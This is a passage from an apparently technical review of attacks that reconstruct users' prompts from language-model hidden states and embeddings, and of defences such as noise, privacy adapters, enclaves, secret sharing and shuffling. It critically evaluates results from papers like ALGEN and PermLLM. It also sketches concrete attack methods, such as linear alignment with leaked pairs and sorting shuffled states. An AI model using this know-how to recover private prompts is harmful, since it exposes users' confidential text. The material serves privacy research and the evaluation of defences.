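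|---|---|---|---|
| Search with the target's own weights | Llama-3 | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Search with Llama-3's weights | Llama-3.1 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Search with adjusted Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 |
| Search with Llama-3's weights | Medical Llama-3 | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Search with adjusted Llama-3 | Medical Llama-3 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| T5 trained on Llama-3.1 | Llama-3 | 78.6 | 40.6 |

The tests didn't all use the same number of prompts, but the gaps are too large for that to explain them. A search is fragile because it runs the wrong model backwards. Let $F$ stand for the layers of the attacker's model, $e$ for the true input embeddings, and $\delta$ for the difference between the two models' hidden states. The search looks for embeddings $\hat{e}$ with $F(\hat{e}) = F(e) + \delta$. If $\delta$ is small, then approximately

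$$\hat{e} - e \approx J^{-1}\delta$$

where $J$ describes how the layers' output responds to small changes in their input. Where that response is weak, even a tiny $\delta$ requires a large change in the embeddings, and the final lookup then picks the wrong token. A trained inverter doesn't reverse the layers. It has learned to produce the same word from many slightly different states, so a small shift often leaves its output unchanged.

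An attacker could therefore train one inverter on a popular public model and try it on models derived from that one. Dai and colleagues did much the same when they inverted a fine-tuned model's activations with an inverter trained on the public version. It is less clear how much a derived model can differ from the original before the inverter stops working. Judging by the searches, Llama-3.1 differs more from Llama-3 than the medical model does, yet the T5 inverter still worked on it.

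The argument from coordinates suggests that an inverter reused unchanged should fail on a model from an unrelated family. An inverter trained on Llama-3.1-8B would accept Mistral-7B's states, which have the same width, but it would probably write fluent text unrelated to the source. It couldn't accept Qwen2.5-7B's states, which have a different width (3,584 numbers).

### Other layers of the same model

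Neighbouring layers of one model share coordinates because each layer adds to the vector it receives. An inverter trained on layer 15 may therefore work quite well on layer 16 but badly on layer 30. Nearest-embedding lookup is an extreme example, since it treats every layer's vectors as input embeddings and becomes much less accurate with depth.

Trained inverters might tolerate a change of layer better, but the experiments with Rep2Text, AVPO and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* don't show whether they do, because they used separate adapters for different layers. Rep2Text already has adapters for six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Running each adapter on the other five layers would give 30 new results without further training.

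### New kinds of text

An inverter can fail on unfamiliar text even when the model stays the same. After training on general instructions, the T5 inverter scored 78.6 on counselling messages but 40.6 on coding problems, which resemble the training data much less. Extending training from three passes to ten improved the results on counselling messages but helped much less with code. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training data must cover every token in the victim's prompts, and that large differences in how often important tokens occur can also cause errors.

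They similarly argue that the adjusted searches improved less on code because the adjustment also used general instructions. The F1 scores don't support this. For the medical model, the adjustment added 11.2 points on counselling messages and 11.0 on coding problems. BLEU did improve more on counselling messages, by 9.7 points compared with 6.1 on coding problems.

Rep2Text was trained only on Wikipedia. When it was tested on invented clinical notes, about 13% of them scored above the Wikipedia average, which Zhao and colleagues describe as partial generalisation. Roughly half of the Wikipedia passages would score above that average. If the 13% applies to ROUGE-1, and the notes' scores are normally distributed with the same spread as Wikipedia's, the notes would average only about 0.22, compared with 0.48 for Wikipedia.

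Part of that drop comes from the format of the output. The inverter occasionally began with web addresses or other text typical of medical sites, so Zhao and colleagues let it generate 24 tokens for notes of up to 16 tokens. The extra words lower ROUGE-1 even when the output contains the whole note. The output for "Diabetic foot ulcer dressed daily" scored only 0.53, although it included the exact sentence among numbered near-copies and an attacker could easily read the note.

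AVPO's training texts were more varied. They included ordinary requests to chatbots, which are similar in form to harmful ones, but no category of clinical summaries. This may be why the inverter recovered the intent of harmful requests, which it had not been trained on, much better than patients' complaints.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing kind of text to the training data, but it matters whether the original data stays in the mix. In a related experiment, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* took a reader trained on classification and gist questions and trained it further on only questions about facts. Its BERTScore on facts rose from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on the original questions fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on both together gave 0.361 on facts and kept the original score at 0.314. An inverter adapted only to code might likewise get worse at ordinary prose.

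### Aligning two spaces with a few examples

The results in this part are for sentence embeddings, not for the hidden states of large language models.

The idea of mapping one embedding space to another comes from translation, where researchers trained word vectors separately for two languages and then used a bilingual dictionary to learn the mapping. Lample and colleagues later aligned such spaces without a dictionary. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) apply a mapping of this kind to inversion. They first train a generator to reconstruct 150,000 public sentences from the embeddings of their own encoder, FLAN-T5. This step doesn't involve the victim's model.

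The attacker then needs up to 1,000 texts together with the victim's embeddings of them. With $E_V$ for those embeddings, one per row, and $E_A$ for the attacker's own embeddings of the same texts, the attacker finds the matrix

$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert E_V W - E_A \rVert^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression, so $W$ can be computed directly, without gradual training. For a new embedding $e$ from the victim, the attacker computes $eW$ and passes it to the generator. The table gives ROUGE-L scores out of 100. The last column gives the score for the better of the two stages of Vec2Text, the method of Morris and colleagues, trained on the same 1,000 pairs.

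| Source of embeddings | ALGEN | Vec2Text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own encoder | 54.2 | – |
| T5 | 45.8 | 17.4 |
| mT5 | 43.4 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 41.5 | – |
| OpenAI 3-large | 41.3 | – |
| mBERT | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| GTR | 38.3 | 10.3 |
| Random vectors | 7.1 | – |

The first row is the practical ceiling, since the generator does no better even on the embeddings it trained with. The attack on OpenAI's embeddings closed about 73% of the gap between the random baseline and that ceiling. Vec2Text had to learn to write from 1,000 examples, while ALGEN's generator had already learned from 150,000, so Vec2Text's low scores don't mean that it is a worse method when data is plentiful.

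These results are better evidence of shared structure than Rep2Text's. A linear map fitted to 1,000 pairs worked on new sentences, and such a simple map has little capacity to create a correspondence that isn't already there. The map can still stretch and shrink directions, so the distances between texts may differ between the two spaces.

Chen and colleagues also describe an attack with a single leaked pair as partially successful, because it reached a ROUGE-L of about 10. The formula suggests otherwise. With one pair $(e_V, e_A)$, the standard solution turns any new embedding $e$ into

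$$eW = \frac{e \cdot e_V}{\lVert e_V \rVert^2}\; e_A$$

With one pair, the result is always a multiple of the same vector, $e_A$. Only its length and sign can vary, so the generator has almost no information to distinguish one sentence from another. The ROUGE-L score of 10 is not far above the 7.1 for random vectors and probably reflects common words. With 30 pairs, the result can be any combination of 30 vectors, and ROUGE-L rises above 20.

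Other attacks don't need leaked pairs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which an ordinary language model proposes sentences and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model. The attacker uses the replies to keep updating a linear map between the two spaces, which helps score the next proposals. The method needs no advance training, but it does need those queries. All the reconstruction attacks the paper compares need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked pairs.

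The same regression could be tried on hidden states. For states of 4,096 numbers, determining $W$ fully takes at least 4,096 pairs. In the per-token setting, a hundred prompts of 50 tokens would supply 5,000 pairs, provided both models split the text into the same tokens. In the single-vector setting, each text supplies only one pair, but a few thousand texts is still far fewer than the 640,000 that Rep2Text used for each adapter. The attacker would keep the trained inverter and apply $W$ to each state before passing it in. This would also be a fairer test of the platonic hypothesis, especially with a map fitted to shuffled pairs as a control.

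### Other languages

The evidence on languages also comes from sentence embeddings. Chen and colleagues trained separate generators for English, French, German and Spanish, and report that the attack transfers between languages and between domains. *LAGO* (2025) builds on ALGEN and uses information about how similar languages are to carry out few-shot attacks across them.

Scores across languages are hard to interpret. An English generator that receives the embedding of a German sentence might produce an English sentence with the same meaning. Its ROUGE score would be near zero, although an attacker would have learned what the German sentence was about. A fair test would also compare meanings, for instance by translating the output before scoring it.

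A hidden-state inverter can only write text that its decoder's vocabulary covers. Dong and colleagues' inverter uses the vocabulary of the original T5 models, which covers English, French, German and Romanian. It therefore couldn't write out a Chinese or Arabic prompt, even if every token could be identified from the hidden states. A classifier over the target model's own vocabulary could, as long as its training data included those tokens.

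## Defences and what they cost

A defence must make hidden states hard to invert while keeping them usable by the rest of the model. These aims conflict because the later layers need much of the information that an inverter uses. For example, if someone asks for a translation of a private message, the states must carry the whole message or the translation will be wrong.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues express the conflict as an inequality. Let $x$ be the prompt, $A$ the hidden states that reach the server, and $y$ the next token:

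$$I(A; y) \le I(A; x)$$

The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, so states must reveal at least as many bits about the prompt as they do about the next token. This requirement alone leaves plenty of room for a defence, because choosing among the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2's vocabulary takes at most 15 bits, and a prompt can contain hundreds. But the server's layers were trained on ordinary states, and a long answer may eventually depend on any detail of the prompt.

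Protecting the prompt still leaves the reply exposed. In Noorbakhsh and colleagues' set-up, the server runs the model's output layer, so it has access to every word of the reply, which may repeat much of the prompt. Cunningham suggests keeping the last few layers on the user's device as well as the first few.

### Retraining the inverter

An inverter can fail on altered states simply because it wasn't trained on them. Reversing the sign of every number in a hidden state would probably defeat an inverter trained on the originals, but it would remove no information, and an inverter trained on the reversed states should do as well as the first did on the originals. A fair test therefore involves training a new inverter on defended states, and measuring the model's usefulness with the same defence at the same strength. It should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is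 usual in cryptography.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues show how much retraining the attacker can matter. They trained small networks to disguise each hidden state $h$ by adding a correction $\delta(h)$, alongside an attacker that tried to recover the text from the disguised states. That attacker ended at about 50% accuracy, but a new one trained from scratch on the same disguised states recovered more than 85% of the tokens. The paper proves that this kind of disguise can't remove information if the corrections for any two different states differ by less than the states themselves, because two different states then never produce the same disguised state.

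Testing a defence without retraining the inverter is still useful when the attack succeeds, because a retrained inverter should do at least as well. But the attack may fail only because the inverter was not trained on hidden states altered by the defence.

### Noise, dropout and quantisation

Dong and colleagues tested four simple defences on counselling messages, using their T5 inverter to attack hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 8B. They measured the model's usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%.

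| Defence | Inversion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits | Almost unaffected | Slight drop at 4 bits |
| Dropout of 70% or more | Similarity above 70 | Close to guessing |
| Noise in input embeddings, $\sigma = 0.01$ | Almost unaffected | Below 40% |
| Noise in input embeddings, $\sigma \ge 0.05$ | Blocked | Close to guessing |
| Laplace noise in the states, $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ | Almost unaffected | Mild drop |

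Dropout sets a random share of the numbers in each state to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Dong and colleagues conclude that their attack still works under dropout, because the cosine similarity between reconstructions and sources stayed above 70 even when the model could barely answer a question. But unrelated texts can also score above zero, so a score of 70 may mean only that the reconstruction was on the right subject. Token F1 would show whether the attack recovered the actual words.

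Dong and colleagues don't report retraining the inverter on defended states. This doesn't weaken their main conclusion, because the original inverter already succeeded in most rows, but a retrained inverter might recover much more under dropout. The test also puts the defender at a disadvantage, because nobody trained the later layers to cope with noise either. A model can be fine-tuned to do so, but Dong and colleagues write that this has been limited to small language models because larger ones lose too much performance.

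The last row of the table uses differential privacy, which limits how much a random output can reveal about the data behind it. Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition for two datasets that differ in one person's record. For hidden states, the comparison is between two possible states, $h$ and $h'$. A random procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set of outputs $S$,

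$$\Pr[M(h) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(h') \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, any output is at most about 1.1 times as likely under one state as under the other, so an attacker learns very little from it. This holds for every inverter, retrained or not. With $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$, the ratio can reach about 10<sup>2171</sup>, so the attacker could be almost certain which state produced the output, and the guarantee has no practical value.

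The usual way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that the protected value can change. Dong and colleagues print this ratio upside down, which would mean more noise for weaker privacy. They clip each number in the state to between −200 and 200, so $\Delta$ is 400, and at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ the noise has a scale of 0.08. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the scale would be 400, twice the largest value that clipping allows, and the model couldn't use the result. This calculation seems to cover only one of the state's 4,096 numbers. Privacy losses add up, so with a noise scale of 0.08 the $\varepsilon$ for the whole state would be about 20 million.

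Search-based attacks provide a useful second test of a defence because they need no retraining. Dong and colleagues' own search recovered nothing meaningful from states with Laplace noise, even at the weakest setting. Qu and colleagues' search was much more successful when each participant in the chain added Gaussian noise to Llama-65B's activations. Token accuracy fell from 88.4% without noise to 87.7% at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 79.5% at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 1$, the perplexity of the model's output had risen to 14.2, which Qu and colleagues consider a severe loss of quality. Rounding the activations to 4 bits reduced the attack's accuracy substantially but raised perplexity to 28.3.

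Hidden states grow as they pass through a model, so the same amount of noise may obscure an early state but barely disturb a late one. In a test by Noorbakhsh and colleagues, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ at each of the first four layers of Llama-2 7B cut a retrained attacker's accuracy on airline reviews from 88% to 17%. Results would be easier to compare if researchers reported noise as a fraction of the state's typical size.

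### Mixing up frequencies

*Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* also proposes a defence against Embed Parrot. The defence uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves with different frequencies.

The defender first divides the frequencies at random into several groups and picks one group, $v_1, \dots, v_m$. If $c$ is the list of wave strengths for a hidden state, the defence replaces it with

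$$c'_{v_j} = c_{v_j} + c_{v_{j+1}} \quad (j < m)$$

and sets every other strength to zero. It then converts the waves back into an ordinary vector. The state therefore loses most of its frequencies, and each one that remains also contains a neighbour from the group.

| Model | Layer with the transform | ROUGE-1 | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0 | 8.96 | 5.44 | 8.85 |
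| Llama2-7B | 30 | 16.48 | 5.44 | 9.13 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0 | 61.58 | 6.17 | 9.00 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 28 | 26.98 | 6.17 | 10.26 |

Without the defence, Embed Parrot's ROUGE-1 was about 66 for Llama2 and 75 for ChatGLM. With it, the Llama2 score fell to 16 or 9. This drop may overstate the protection, since *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models* doesn't describe retraining Embed Parrot on the transformed states. An attacker could do this easily, because the defender saves the transform and keeps using it.

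The perplexities suggest that retraining Embed Parrot on the transformed states would work. Applying the transform at Llama2's first layer raises the model's prediction loss by only about 0.7 bits per token. The loss would rise far more if the transform had erased most of the text, so much of the text must still reach the later layers. Embed Parrot probably failed because it wasn't trained on states like these.

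### Adapters that compete with an attacker

The most thorough attempt to remove information from hidden states comes from Noorbakhsh and colleagues. Their defence places a small network, called a privacy adapter, after each of the first four layers on the user's device. Each adapter squeezes the state from 4,096 numbers down to $r$, usually 256 to 1,024, and expands it again:

$$G(h) = \mathrm{LN}\big(W_{\text{up}}\, \mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_{\text{down}}\, h))\big)$$

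The output replaces the state instead of being added to it, which avoids the problem with added corrections. The model's own layers stay frozen.

Ideally, the adapters would minimise the mutual information between the prompt and the states. Nobody can compute this directly, so the method uses an attacker's success as a stand-in. With $q$ for a classifier that guesses each token $x_j$ from its own state $A_j$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ for the model's loss on the next token, training solves

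$$\min_{G}\, \max_{q}\;\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log q(x_j \mid A_j)\Big] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$$

The classifier takes three steps to improve its guesses, then the adapters take one step to make those guesses worse while keeping the model's predictions good. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on privacy.

The paper backs this up with an upper limit on the chance that any attack recovers an entire prompt of $n$ tokens, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary:

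$$\Pr[\hat{x} = x] \le \frac{I(x; A) + 1}{n \log_2 |V|}$$

For a 32-token prompt to Llama-2, the denominator is about 480 bits. If the states revealed only 47 bits, no attacker could succeed more than 10% of the time. But the proof assumes that every token sequence is equally likely, and real prompts are far more predictable.

The adapters also don't guarantee a small $I(x; A)$. The paper's upper bound on the information in each state is the total number of bits in its $r$ numbers. With 256 numbers of 16 bits each, the bound is 4,096 bits, while identifying a token takes only 15. The formula then limits the probability to at most 273, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The adapters, like the model's own layers, may still keep every prompt distinct, so the case for them rests on experiments.

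The table below gives the token accuracy of an attacker trained from scratch on defended hidden states from Llama-2 7B, followed by the model's perplexity. The adapters use $r = 256$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% / 33 | 85.1% / 17 | 94.7% / 10 |
| Projection to 256 dimensions (PCA) | 87.2% / 47 | 82.6% / 27 | 94.6% / 12 |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 64.9% / 75 | 61.1% / 32 | 85.8% / 17 |
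| Laplace noise, scale 0.5 | 10.9% / 7,580 | 19.9% / 16,316 | 43.9% / 2,636 |
| Privacy adapters | 63.4% / 90 | 53.7% / 60 | 53.8% / 12 |

The paper's own comparison makes the adapters look more effective, with attack accuracies of 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2%. The paper labels these as results for a fresh attacker, but they are identical to the scores of the attacker trained alongside the adapters. The figures above for a fresh attacker come from the paper's main results.

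After this correction, the adapters protect airline reviews about as well as mild Laplace noise does, but with higher perplexity. On medical text they protect more than the noise but also raise perplexity more. They are clearly better on both measures only on legal text. The comparison is uncertain because noise performs worse in the paper's separate noise experiments, where Laplace noise with a scale of 0.2 left 69% accuracy on airline reviews at a perplexity of 299.

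Noorbakhsh and colleagues also report that fresh attackers closely match the training attacker, which would mean that the adapters had removed information. The two score within a few points of each other in most cases, but with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $r = 256$ on medical text, the training attacker scored 12.5% and a fresh one 34.8%. The adapters had evidently learned partly to defeat the specific attacker they were trained against. On airline reviews, the fresh attacker did slightly better with 256 dimensions than with 1,024, although a narrower bottleneck should leak less. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain some of these differences.

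The attackers in these tests are also limited. The classifiers treat each position separately, as the training objective does. Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave an attacker that uses the whole sequence to future work. A T5-style inverter could use neighbouring states and learned language patterns to fill in tokens that a classifier misses. The training texts were also at most 32 tokens long.

### What counts as protected

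The paper's main claim is a reduction in attack success of up to 35%. According to its introduction, the figure refers to sensitive tokens, whose recovery fell by up to 35 percentage points relative to common ones. Common tokens are the 118 most frequent function words, punctuation marks and similar items, and all others count as sensitive. At the strongest setting, attackers still recovered 54% to 58% of sensitive tokens, compared with 85% to 89% at the weakest.

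Some tokens that the paper counts as protected were recovered with little change in meaning. The inverter reconstructed a question about patients with "Gangrene" as "What information do you have for individuals with gangrene?" The paper counts both "patients" and "Gangrene" as protected, the second only because the capital letter was lost. It also counts the change from "Good service" to "nice service" in an airline review. Exact token accuracy is a poor measure here because it treats changes that preserve the meaning as successes for the defence.

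In other examples the defence did protect private details. One legal text said that the applicant "was born in 1931 and lives in Milan", and the inverter recovered neither the year nor the city. Perplexity on legal text rose only from 7.8 to 11.9 in the paper's main results, but this can understate how much useful information the model loses, because perplexity averages over the whole text and legal boilerplate is easy to predict without knowing where anyone lives. If the server can't read "Milan" either, it can't answer a question about Milanese property law. Asking the defended model questions that depend on the protected details would show this loss.

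The adapters add little delay. When the client was a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI on devices, they increased the total time by 5.6% to 8.4%. For Llama-2 7B, the total time rose from 49.9 to 54.1 milliseconds.

Running more layers on the device is an even simpler defence, but it appears to achieve little. Without adapters, moving the split from after layer 4 to after layer 16 quadrupled the device's work but lowered a fresh attacker's accuracy on medical text only from 84.7% to 81.1%. Dong and colleagues speculate that transformers are easy to invert because all their layers have the same width, and that a model with layers of varying width might leak less. The adapters resemble this idea, but nobody has tested it by training a whole language model that way.

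### Enclaves

A defender can also leave the states unaltered and try to stop anyone from reading them. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Some processors and graphics cards, including Nvidia's H100, now support enclaves. Dong and colleagues recommend confidential computing as the measure companies could adopt immediately, with extra precautions against side channels, such as timing patterns that reveal what happens inside the enclave.

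The whole computation has to stay inside the enclave. A small enclave might have room for only the first one or two layers, and would then pass their hidden states, which are the easiest for an attacker to invert, to an ordinary processor.

Running a model entirely in an enclave on a central processor is slow, because graphics cards do this work much faster. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between an enclave and an untrusted graphics card. Without further protection, an attack on the states that reached the card reconstructed prompts with 80% accuracy. SpliTEE masks those states with noise calibrated for differential privacy. With the noise added, even an attacker who knew how it worked learned no more than an unrelated prompt would have revealed, which is a good baseline because any two prompts share some words. The divided system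 ran nearly twice as fast as one entirely inside Intel's TDX enclave.

A design like this can partly escape the conflict between privacy and usefulness. Suppose the enclave adds noise $r$ to a state and asks the card to multiply the result by a weight matrix $W$. If the enclave already knows $rW$, it can remove the noise afterwards:

$$(h + r)W - rW = hW$$

The card never receives $h$, and the enclave gets the exact product. The method doesn't work directly for nonlinear steps, and preparing $rW$ takes extra computation.

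Enclaves don't help when the recipient of the states might invert them, as a dishonest safety auditor could. The company could instead run the auditor's classifier itself and share only the verdicts, which contain far too few bits to reconstruct a prompt. The auditor would then have to trust the company to run the classifier honestly, though an enclave could perhaps prove that it did.

### Encryption and secret sharing

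Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the server never has a readable hidden state. According to *LLM-Redactor* (2026), it makes a full language model 10,000 to 100,000 times slower, so a one-second answer would take about 3 to 28 hours. *LLM-Redactor* demonstrates the technique only on a small classifier that labels text as sensitive or not.

Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers instead. In the simplest version, the client picks a random number $s$ for each secret number $h$ and sends $s$ to one server and $h - s$ to the other. Neither server learns anything alone, but together they can add the shares and recover $h$, so the method is secure only if they don't cooperate. Each server can multiply its share by known weights on its own, but nonlinear steps require the servers to exchange messages. Over a slow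 connection, these exchanges take up most of the running time. Noorbakhsh and colleagues cite a figure of 14 minutes per token for cryptographic methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about 23 hours.

Using secret sharing for only part of the model is much faster than using it throughout, but can leave the main weakness, exposed activations, in place. *LLM-Redactor* also tests a version that hides the tokens while the servers look up their embeddings, then runs the remaining layers on unprotected activations. No single server receives the token IDs, but a server that runs the later layers still has access to everything an inverter needs.

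Another way to use several parties is to give each one only some of the tokens. Each party could still read its own share, because Luo, Yu and Xiao's classifier can identify a token from a single hidden state. A party with every third state might recover a third of the words and guess some of the others from context. Attention also needs information from other positions, so the parties would have to exchange data, which might reveal more of the text.

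### Shuffled states

Shuffling takes much less computation than encryption. The client rearranges the 4,096 numbers in each state in a secret order, and the server uses weights rearranged to match. The two changes cancel out, as in the earlier example of a rotated model, so the answers stay the same. An inverter trained on ordinary states would fail completely, so shuffling looks like an ideal defence if the test doesn't retrain the inverter on shuffled states.

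*Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023) explains why it isn't safe to shuffle the numbers in every hidden state the same way. An attacker who knows the original of one shuffled state can match the numbers, work out the order and undo it everywhere. Shuffling the tokens instead is even weaker for short texts, since four tokens have only 24 possible orders. The protocol therefore uses three different shuffles for every layer, and the paper argues that this resists both guessing and attacks that use known originals.

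*PermLLM* (2024) combines shuffling with secret sharing and claims private inference within three seconds over a long-distance connection. It too relies on the number of possible orders. Attention scores from 32 heads have more than 32! orders, or about 10<sup>35</sup>, which is too many for anyone to guess the right one.

But an attacker may not need the order. Shuffling a state doesn't change which numbers it contains, so anyone with the original weights can sort the numbers in a candidate's hidden state and compare them with the sorted numbers in the observed one. If the model is decoder-only and the attacker can tell which state belongs to which position, the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, as SipIt does. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token prompt then requires at most 640,000 candidates. *PermLLM* acknowledges that sorted states could be compared, but it underestimates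 the risk in this case by describing the attack as an exponential-time search through all possible inputs, of which there are about 10<sup>90</sup> for the same prompt. A trained inverter could also learn from sorted states, though it would lose the information about which number came from which place.

*PermLLM* has a better protection than the number of possible orders, because it reveals the shuffled values to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the model provider. Systems that show shuffled states to the server lack this protection. *CENTAUR* (December 2024) tested such a system against reconstruction attacks, including some that tried to work out the secret order, and stated that no existing work had broken shuffled transformer states. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) cites a newer paper on attacking and defending private inference,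 *Hidden No More* (Rahul Thomas and colleagues, 2025). Anyone relying on shuffling should test it against an attacker who has the public weights and sorts the states.

### Changing the text first

A user can also alter the prompt before the model reads it. Even a perfect inverter then recovers only the altered text, so retraining gives the attacker no advantage. *LLM-Redactor* tests a version that replaces words with similar ones at random, using differential privacy to set the rate. The chance of replacing each eligible word is

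$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The default setting of $\varepsilon = 4$ replaces 1.8% of words, or about one in 56. Replacing a quarter of them would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1. *LLM-Redactor* recommends random replacement mainly as a backup, to give some protection to sensitive content that a detector misses.

How much the answer suffers depends on which words change. A doctor's question will usually get the same answer if the patient has a different name, but not if the patient has a different disease.
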